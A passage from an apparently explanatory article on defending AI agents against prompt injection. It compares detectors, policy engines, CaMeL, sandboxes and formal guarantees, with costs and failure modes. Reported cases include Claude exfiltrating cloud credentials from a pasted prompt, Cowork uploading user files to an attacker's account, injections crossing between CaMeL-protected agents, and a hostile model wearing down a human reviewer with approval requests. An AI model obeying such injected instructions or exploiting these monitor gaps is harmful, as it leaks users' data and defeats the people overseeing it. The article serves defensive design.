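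Both of these studies limited contexts to 32,000 tokens, which the support ticket exceeds at its fifth call. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones. Probes that average their scores over all the tokens can miss a short hostile passage surrounded by harmless text, so the researchers built one that uses the highest token score instead. This helped, and Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini. The probes still didn't greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to them.

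Only the organisation that runs the model can read its activations. A retailer that uses a public model provider depends on whatever probes the provider runs, and usually can't set the threshold. Anthropic runs injection probes on tool results in many of its products, according to Kale and Vishwanath. Dong and colleagues found that a probe on Qwen3-8B detected injections in other models' recorded sessions about as well as those models' own probes did. The retailer could run this small model itself as a partial substitute, but would have to pay to process the text a second time. Because a probe runs during the model call, it can stop the model from answering but can't stop a card number from reaching the provider.

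### Running the check beside the model call

The harness can start the check and the model call together, then wait for both before using the answer. A check that takes *t*₁ seconds adds all of that time to the call if it runs first. If it runs in parallel with a model call that takes *t*₂ seconds, it adds only the time by which *t*₁ exceeds *t*₂. A judge that needs 0.8 seconds would add 40 seconds over the ticket's 50 calls if it ran first, but no delay if it ran in parallel and the model took three seconds to answer each call.

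This is safe for the agent's actions as long as the harness holds every proposed tool call until the verdict arrives. The harness also has to hold the answer to the customer, because many chat products display text as the model writes it, and a customer may have read half of a forbidden answer before the check ends. Anthropic's weapons classifier checks the answer in small batches during generation and blocks everything after the first alarm, which limits the leak but doesn't prevent it. The harness also can't hold calls to the provider's hosted tools.

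A parallel check finds a secret in the context only after the provider has received it. The retailer also pays for a model answer it throws away, while AWS doesn't charge for the model when its filter blocks the input. It makes sense to run the exact checks first, because a search for card numbers or missing rules takes far less time than a model call, and to run the slow detectors in parallel.

### Redaction and prompt caching

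Prompt caching makes an agent that resends its whole history much cheaper to run. Suppose the retailer's main model costs $3 per million input tokens and a tenth of that for cached tokens. The ticket's 5.9 million tokens would cost $17.70 without caching. With caching, the model computes each piece once and reads it from the cache afterwards, so the bill falls to about $2.35.

The provider can reuse the cache only up to the first token that differs from the old context, and must recompute everything from that point on. Redacting text near the start therefore makes the provider recompute nearly all of the context, even if only one card number has changed.

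In the support ticket, the order record with the card number enters the context at the fourth call, after 28,000 tokens. If the inspector masks the number before that call, the provider never stores the original and the redaction costs nothing extra. If the inspector finds the number only at the 30th call, the provider must recompute 104,000 tokens that it would otherwise have read from the cache. This adds about $0.28 and makes the customer wait longer for that answer.

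Masking the number again at every call doesn't disrupt caching if the filter always inserts the same placeholder. If the placeholder contains a random code or the current time, it changes at each call, and every call from the fifth onwards recomputes everything after the order record. The ticket's bill then rises from $2.35 to about $14, more than the retailer would pay for rescanning each context with the judge.

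Inconsistent verdicts also invalidate the cache, because each reversal changes the context. Language models can give different verdicts on the same text, so a judge that rereads everything may quarantine a product page at one call and allow it at the next. Storing verdicts prevents these reversals and saves the cost of rereading.

The harness can also protect the cache by putting warnings, risk scores and restored policy rules at the end of the context instead of the beginning. Compaction rewrites the history and breaks the cache anyway, so the harness can leave non-urgent edits, such as removing an outdated record, until then, but it should mask a card number immediately.

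### What false alarms cost

Reviewing a detector's alarms can cost much more than running the detector. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% per segment, a detector raises an alarm on about a third of harmless tickets. If an employee who costs $30 an hour needs two minutes to review each alarm, a review costs $1, and the average harmless ticket costs 34 cents in review time. That is more than twice the 13 cents AWS would charge for checking the ticket's new text. Review would cost 99 cents per ticket at a rate of 1% per segment, and about 4 cents at 0.01%. The retailer would therefore often save money by paying more for a detector that raises fewer false alarms.

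False alarms also delay customers, because a held ticket waits until an employee is free. That could take a few minutes during the day or a whole night after closing time. An automatic follow-up check may take only a second, which is the main reason to put one between the detector and the employee.

The effect of a false alarm also depends on whether the agent can recover. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate of Claude Code's classifier, 50 harmless actions would have an 18% chance of triggering at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. Claude Code lets the agent try another way, so a false alarm normally leads to one more attempt rather than a failed task. But according to Anthropic, Claude Code ends the process when repeated refusals reach a limit and no person is there to ask. A support agent running overnight would need a queue for tickets left unfinished this way.

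People may also respond to false alarms by turning off the check. Claude Code has an option that skips all permission requests, and Anthropic built auto mode partly to give users a safer alternative. A manager whose support queue is growing might raise the detector's threshold or let calls through when the check fails. Either change lowers the retailer's bill, but the lost protection won't affect its costs until an attack succeeds.

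An operator can measure how often an inspector raises alarms by running it on real traffic without acting on its verdicts. Cunningham and colleagues did this with Anthropic's probe system throughout December 2025 and measured the 0.05% refusal rate. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage. Both rates can be used directly in the cost formula, whereas benchmark figures would have been a poor guide to Anthropic's own traffic.

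## Would checks on the agent's actions be enough?

The retailer could avoid most of these drawbacks by checking only what the agent tries to do, without reading the context. A proposed refund is a short record with an order number, an amount and a recipient, and code can check each field against a rule. The delivery firm's sentence "please refund this customer in full" has no such fields.

### The case for guarding actions

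Security specialists from AWS and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, made this case in September 2026 in guidance for companies that already run agents. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* quotes their rule that "the model is never the control." They consider default-deny at the tool call the most important pattern, where a policy engine refuses every call that no rule permits. Existing engines such as Cedar and Open Policy Agent can do this. Under the guidance, calls with serious consequences go to a person, however high the confidence score.

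AWS's *Agentic security* adds that no single component should combine access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The retailer's support agent has all three.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares the model to a program running on an operating system. The operating system doesn't have to trust the program, because it controls which files the program can open. Similarly, if the system blocks a forbidden action in time, there is no security violation, whether the model proposed the action because of an injection, a mistake or its own aims. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) applies the same reasoning to injections, which have a security consequence only when the resulting call reaches a real tool.

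*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared several defences on the same 13 tasks, testing each with 156 attacks on each of two small open-weight models. The strongest monitor permitted only the calls that the user's task justified and stopped confidential data from leaving. The models proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of attacks, but the monitor let it through in only 1.3% and 7.7%. Adding a warning to the prompt reduced the share of injections that the larger model obeyed from 86% to 55%, but the smaller model's share fell only from 67% to 65%.

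Marking outside text and running a detector on it reduced those rates to 12% and 0%, so the text-based defence did better than the monitor with the larger model. But the attacks were fixed, and detectors do much worse against attackers who revise their attempts. Aljumaily and colleagues also simulated such attackers, and every text-based defence eventually failed. The simulation assumed that repeated attempts wear these defences down, which the detector's result on the larger model contradicted.

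The quality of the monitor also matters. A simple list of allowed tools would have let through 27 of the 33 working attack variants. Basic checks on the tools' arguments would have let through 18, more careful checks 6, and the strongest monitor 1.

### How a policy engine decides

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, describe an engine that also remembers what the agent has already done. In their main example, an agent has to email the public part of a private report to Alice, once. Before the agent starts, the application declares the following rules:

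- The text of the email must come from the tool that removes the report's private fields.
- The recipient must be the address that one particular directory lookup returned.
- The agent may attempt to send the email once.

The agent passes the email tool a handle (a name for a stored result), never the text itself. The engine uses the handle to look up the value and the tool that produced it, so the agent can't submit the private report while describing it as the public summary.

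| Proposed email | What the engine checks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary to Alice's address | Label, source, recipient and remaining attempts | Allow |
| Whole report to Alice | The report's label is confidential | Reject |
| A second email, even if the first failed | The single attempt is used up | Reject |
| Public text from another tool | The text has the wrong source | Reject |
| An edited summary with the approval for the original | An approval covers one exact call | Reject |

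The retailer could write similar rules for refunds. The order number would have to match the ticket, the amount could not exceed the price in the order record, and each order could have only one refund. An injected request for a second refund would then fail even if it persuaded the agent.

Shivakumar and colleagues tested an earlier version of the policy with two open-weight models, Qwen and Hermes. Without a guard, fixed attacks made Qwen send the private report in 15 of 20 runs and Hermes in 1 of 20. With Agenra, neither model sent it in 20 runs, and a simpler handwritten guard did equally well. The attacks still disrupted the work. Qwen finished 5 of 20 tasks and Hermes 10 of 20, with or without a guard. In trials with Claude models, no attack succeeded even without a guard, so those trials couldn't show a security benefit.

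Running a workflow of three to five tool calls took about 1 to 3 milliseconds, including the time the tools themselves took. This is negligible compared with the time a model call takes.

The engine enforces only the rules someone has declared. The earlier policy had no rule about the source of the email's text, and when the researchers replayed the recorded calls, it allowed five that the handwritten guard blocked. Adding the rule stopped all five. The agent could still run the approved tool on an attacker's document and send the result, until the researchers added another rule about that tool's input.

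Changing a policy can also have unintended effects. Suppose one permission allows a single deletion of file B and the next allows a single deletion of file A. An administrator then extends the first permission to cover either file. Because the engine uses the first permission that fits, deleting A now uses up that permission. The agent can then delete A again but can no longer delete B. Agenra includes a checker for such changes. Of 51 test revisions, it approved all 21 that preserved every existing workflow and none of the 30 that broke one.

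### Keeping outside text from the planner

A stricter design limits what the planning model reads. CaMeL, a 2025 system, divides the agent between two models. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program containing every step. The quarantined model reads emails and web pages, but has no tools and can only return values to the program. An interpreter runs the program and attaches tags, called capabilities, to each value. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the tags record where the value came from and who may read it, and the interpreter checks them against the operator's policies at each tool call.

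For the damaged order, the program might have these steps:

1. Fetch the order record and the delivery firm's email.
2. Ask the quarantined model whether the email confirms the damage.
3. If it does, refund the price in the order record, with an employee's approval if the price is above $200.

The email can affect whether the program reaches the refund, but it can't add a step that sends money elsewhere. Aljumaily and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. This drop was smaller than with the label rules in FIDES.

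CaMeL does more than check actions, because its protection depends on what enters the privileged model's context. It keeps all outside text out of that context instead of searching for hostile text.

The rule also excludes some tasks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that a design with two models can't perform a task whose steps are in the untrusted data, such as following the return instructions in a seller's email. An attacker can also make the quarantined model return a false value, and only the policies on tool calls limit the damage. Information can also leak through the program's choices. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that CaMeL doesn't always tag values when the program's path depends on them. For example, a program that sends one of two harmless messages depending on a secret reveals one fact about the secret, though neither message contains it.

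The protection can disappear when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) protected each of three agents with CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one sent notifications, and an orchestrator passed work between them. The user asked for a summary to be sent to Julie on Slack, and the researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the data to someone else. The first two programs ran as planned. But the orchestrator included the summary in its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request. The notification agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

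The remedy was to send trusted instructions and untrusted values through separate channels. In a benchmark of such systems, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with separate channels. The agents completed fewer tasks with separate channels, but the loss was modest for the strongest models. A provenance label on the summary would have given a pre-call check on the notification agent the same warning.

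### The prompt an employee pasted

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, but the user may be passing on an attacker's words. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking email asking for help running a prompt. The employee pasted the prompt into Claude Code. Most of it read like routine setup instructions, but one step told Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs.

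Those runs all used one prompt, so they show how reliably it worked after someone pasted it, not how often employees would fall for such an email.

Anthropic's defences in the model compare what the agent does with what the user wants. In this case the hostile instruction was the user's request, so a classifier had nothing anomalous to detect. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would also have run it. Inspecting the full context would not have helped either, because the evidence of fraud was in the employee's inbox.

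A limit on the environment would have stopped the theft. A sandbox restricts the files and network connections available to the programs that an agent runs. If the credentials file had been outside the sandbox, Claude couldn't have read it. If the network rules had refused the outside address, the data would have stayed on the machine whatever the user's message said. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets programs read files but blocks the network, so it would have relied on the network block to stop the theft. The sandbox also reduced permission requests by 84%, since the agent can work freely inside it.

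An exact rule on the context could have caught the credentials if the agent had printed them before sending them. But a command can read a file and send its contents in one step, so the model never receives the text.

Limits on the environment can fail too. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, allowed connections to Anthropic's own API because the product needs them. An outside researcher showed that a file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network rule allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the approved list. Anthropic now also checks that each request uses the session's own key.

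Anthropic says the model's defences had nothing anomalous to catch in this case either. That claim is less convincing than for the phishing exercise, because the instructions came from a file rather than the user. An injection detector could have flagged them, though it might have missed them.

AWS applies similar limits to data. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents' data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes an agent that serves the sales and finance departments and passes the identity of the employee who is asking to the database. The database, rather than the agent, controls access and returns only the records that this employee may read. The retailer's order database could likewise be set to return only the logged-in customer's orders, so that Ben's record would never enter Ana's conversation.

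### What an action check can miss

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that filtering text without limiting the agent's authority treats a symptom, and that limiting authority without accounting for untrusted influence addresses only part of the cause. Checks on the agent's actions miss several kinds of harm.

First, checks on tool calls miss harmful answers, such as the support agent telling a customer to call a fraudster's telephone number. An answer can also send data out by itself. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a vulnerability in ChatGPT's Mac application that let an injection store instructions in the assistant's memory. The assistant then included an invisible image in its answers, with the user's conversation in the image's web address. When the application displayed the image, it sent the conversation to the attacker without a tool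 call that a policy engine could check.

Supporters of action checks can reply that displaying an answer is also an action, because it can open a network connection. A rule that blocks images from unknown addresses would have stopped this attack. But the fraudster's telephone number is ordinary text, so a check on the answer would again have to judge the wording.

The second is disclosure to the model provider. For example, the fourth model call sends out the card number even though every tool call on the ticket is correct. An operator could require permission for the model call, as for any other network connection, but would have to inspect the assembled context to decide whether to allow it.

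The third is an allowed action that the model chose for a bad reason. Suppose an email that claims to be from the delivery firm falsely confirms the damage, and the agent refunds $150. The order number, amount and recipient all satisfy the policy. Aljumaily and colleagues found that this was the main harm that got past their strongest monitor, which still allowed a permitted report containing false statements and a permitted email with a phishing link. In the simulation, a fully hostile model did something of this kind in 23.1% of runs, but the average harm was only 0.69 out of 10. That score depended on which tool the model used, so a false report counted as 3 whatever it said. An operator for whom false reports are dangerous would rate the remaining risk higher.

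In the same simulation, requiring human approval for actions once the agent had read outside text reduced harm from 0.69 to 0.26. This required 0.57 approval requests per harmless task, or about one for every two tickets. Human approval without a monitor failed completely against a hostile model, which kept sending requests until the tired reviewer approved one. A fixed limit on requests per run prevented that.

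An action check can be stronger if it has some information about the context. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) considers tool calls that are valid in form but contain data that the recipient shouldn't have. Its monitor gets the source and permitted uses of each protected item from records that the software keeps. If a company may use a customer's income to set a loan's price but not for marketing, the monitor blocks a marketing call that includes the price, even though the call's fields don't show that the price is based on income.

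All eleven real attacks in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* involved a failure to control where information went. The point where an agent makes a call is therefore a good place to block it, but the reason for blocking it often depends on what entered the context earlier.

### Why logs are not a substitute

An operator who accepts these gaps may not be able to find the damage afterwards from logs. Anthropic warns that once a hostile tool result has led the agent to send data out, "the log just shows a successful, authorized API call". Anthropic instead inspects tool results as they arrive, although this adds delay and misses some attacks.

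The argument is strongest against a log that records only actions. A fuller log could help an investigator trace a wrong refund to an email, but it couldn't undo the theft of a password.

The AWS and SANS guidance puts its main control at the tool call, but it also recommends that companies limit each query to what the user may see and filter the results before they reach the model's context window. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which control should still work when the others fail.

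### A clean context or a fenced agent

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proves what each approach could guarantee. A computer checked the proofs with Isabelle, a program for verifying mathematics. Dongol compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys instructions in outside text. A leak is a pair of runs, *r*₁ and *r*₂, with different secrets, in which the attacker sends the same content but observes different results:

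Act(*r*₁) = Act(*r*₂) and Obs(*r*₁) ≠ Obs(*r*₂)

The agent is relatively secure if the reference agent can also leak any pair of secrets that the agent leaks in this way. Suppose a user tells an assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injection that obtains the calendar gives the attacker nothing new, because they could have obtained it by requesting a meeting. If the injection also obtains a password reset code, which the plan never sends, the agent is not relatively secure.

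The result for a clean context is about a sanitiser, a program that rewrites outside text before the model reads it. If the model finds no instruction in any rewritten text, the agent takes the same steps as the reference agent, so it is relatively secure for every plan and every monitor, even one that permits everything.

That would be a good reason to inspect the context if an inspector could meet the condition. The condition covers every possible text, so a detector that misses 15 injections in 100 doesn't meet it. Whether it can be met also depends on the model, since no sanitiser could protect a model that treated every sentence as an order. Dongol suggests an interface that accepts only values in a fixed form, as CaMeL can, or a model trained to ignore instructions in data, though training can't prove that the model will always ignore them. Even a context free of injected instructions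 can contain lies, and both agents would believe a false report of damage.

When the agent first reads untrusted content, a fence permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. Dongol proves that an agent with a fence is relatively secure for every plan, whatever text the attacker sends. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the secrets don't affect when the model obeys an injection. The attacker may see the content and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing.

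On the support ticket, a fence would have the same drawback as the integrity rule in FIDES, because the delivery firm's email would make the agent lose the tools it needs to finish the job. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent loses the same tools. Even a monitor that refuses everything passes the test. The fence must also be in place before the agent reads the email, because a delay of even one step leaves time for an injected call.

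Requiring an employee's approval can let the agent keep a tool, but the approval should cover the exact call. If the employee approves "one email", an injection can make the agent use that approval to send a different email first. If the employee approves the exact message and recipient, the injection can only make the agent send that message early.

Both results apply to agents that fix their plan before reading outside text. The support agent chooses each step as it goes, so neither guarantee covers it without a redesign. The definition also concerns only leaks, so it doesn't cover an injection that triggers an unjustified refund without revealing anything.

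The controls fail in different ways, which is the main argument for combining them:

| Control | What it sees | What it stops | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules on the assembled context | Everything the harness sends | Known secrets on their way to the provider, missing policy text, text in the wrong role | Can't judge meaning or read what the provider adds |
| Injection detector | The wording of outside text | Many crude injections, before the model reads them | Misses reworded attacks and flags harmless text |
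| Provenance labels | The source of each piece of context | Risky actions after untrusted text, data going to the wrong reader | Labels spread until they block useful work |
| Tool-call policy engine | The tool, its arguments and sometimes their sources | Calls that no rule permits | Misses undeclared requirements, allowed calls made for bad reasons, and harmful answers |
| Planner that never reads outside text | The user's request | Extra steps that an injection tries to add | Trusts the user, can't follow steps found in outside text, and may act on false values |
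| Approval by a person | One proposed action and its explanation | Serious actions that look wrong | The reviewer gets tired or lacks the facts |
| Sandbox and network limits | Files and destinations | Access beyond the boundary, whoever asked for it | Data leaves through an approved destination |
| Access rights in the database | The user's identity and the requested record | Other people's records reaching the agent | Doesn't control what the agent does with permitted records |
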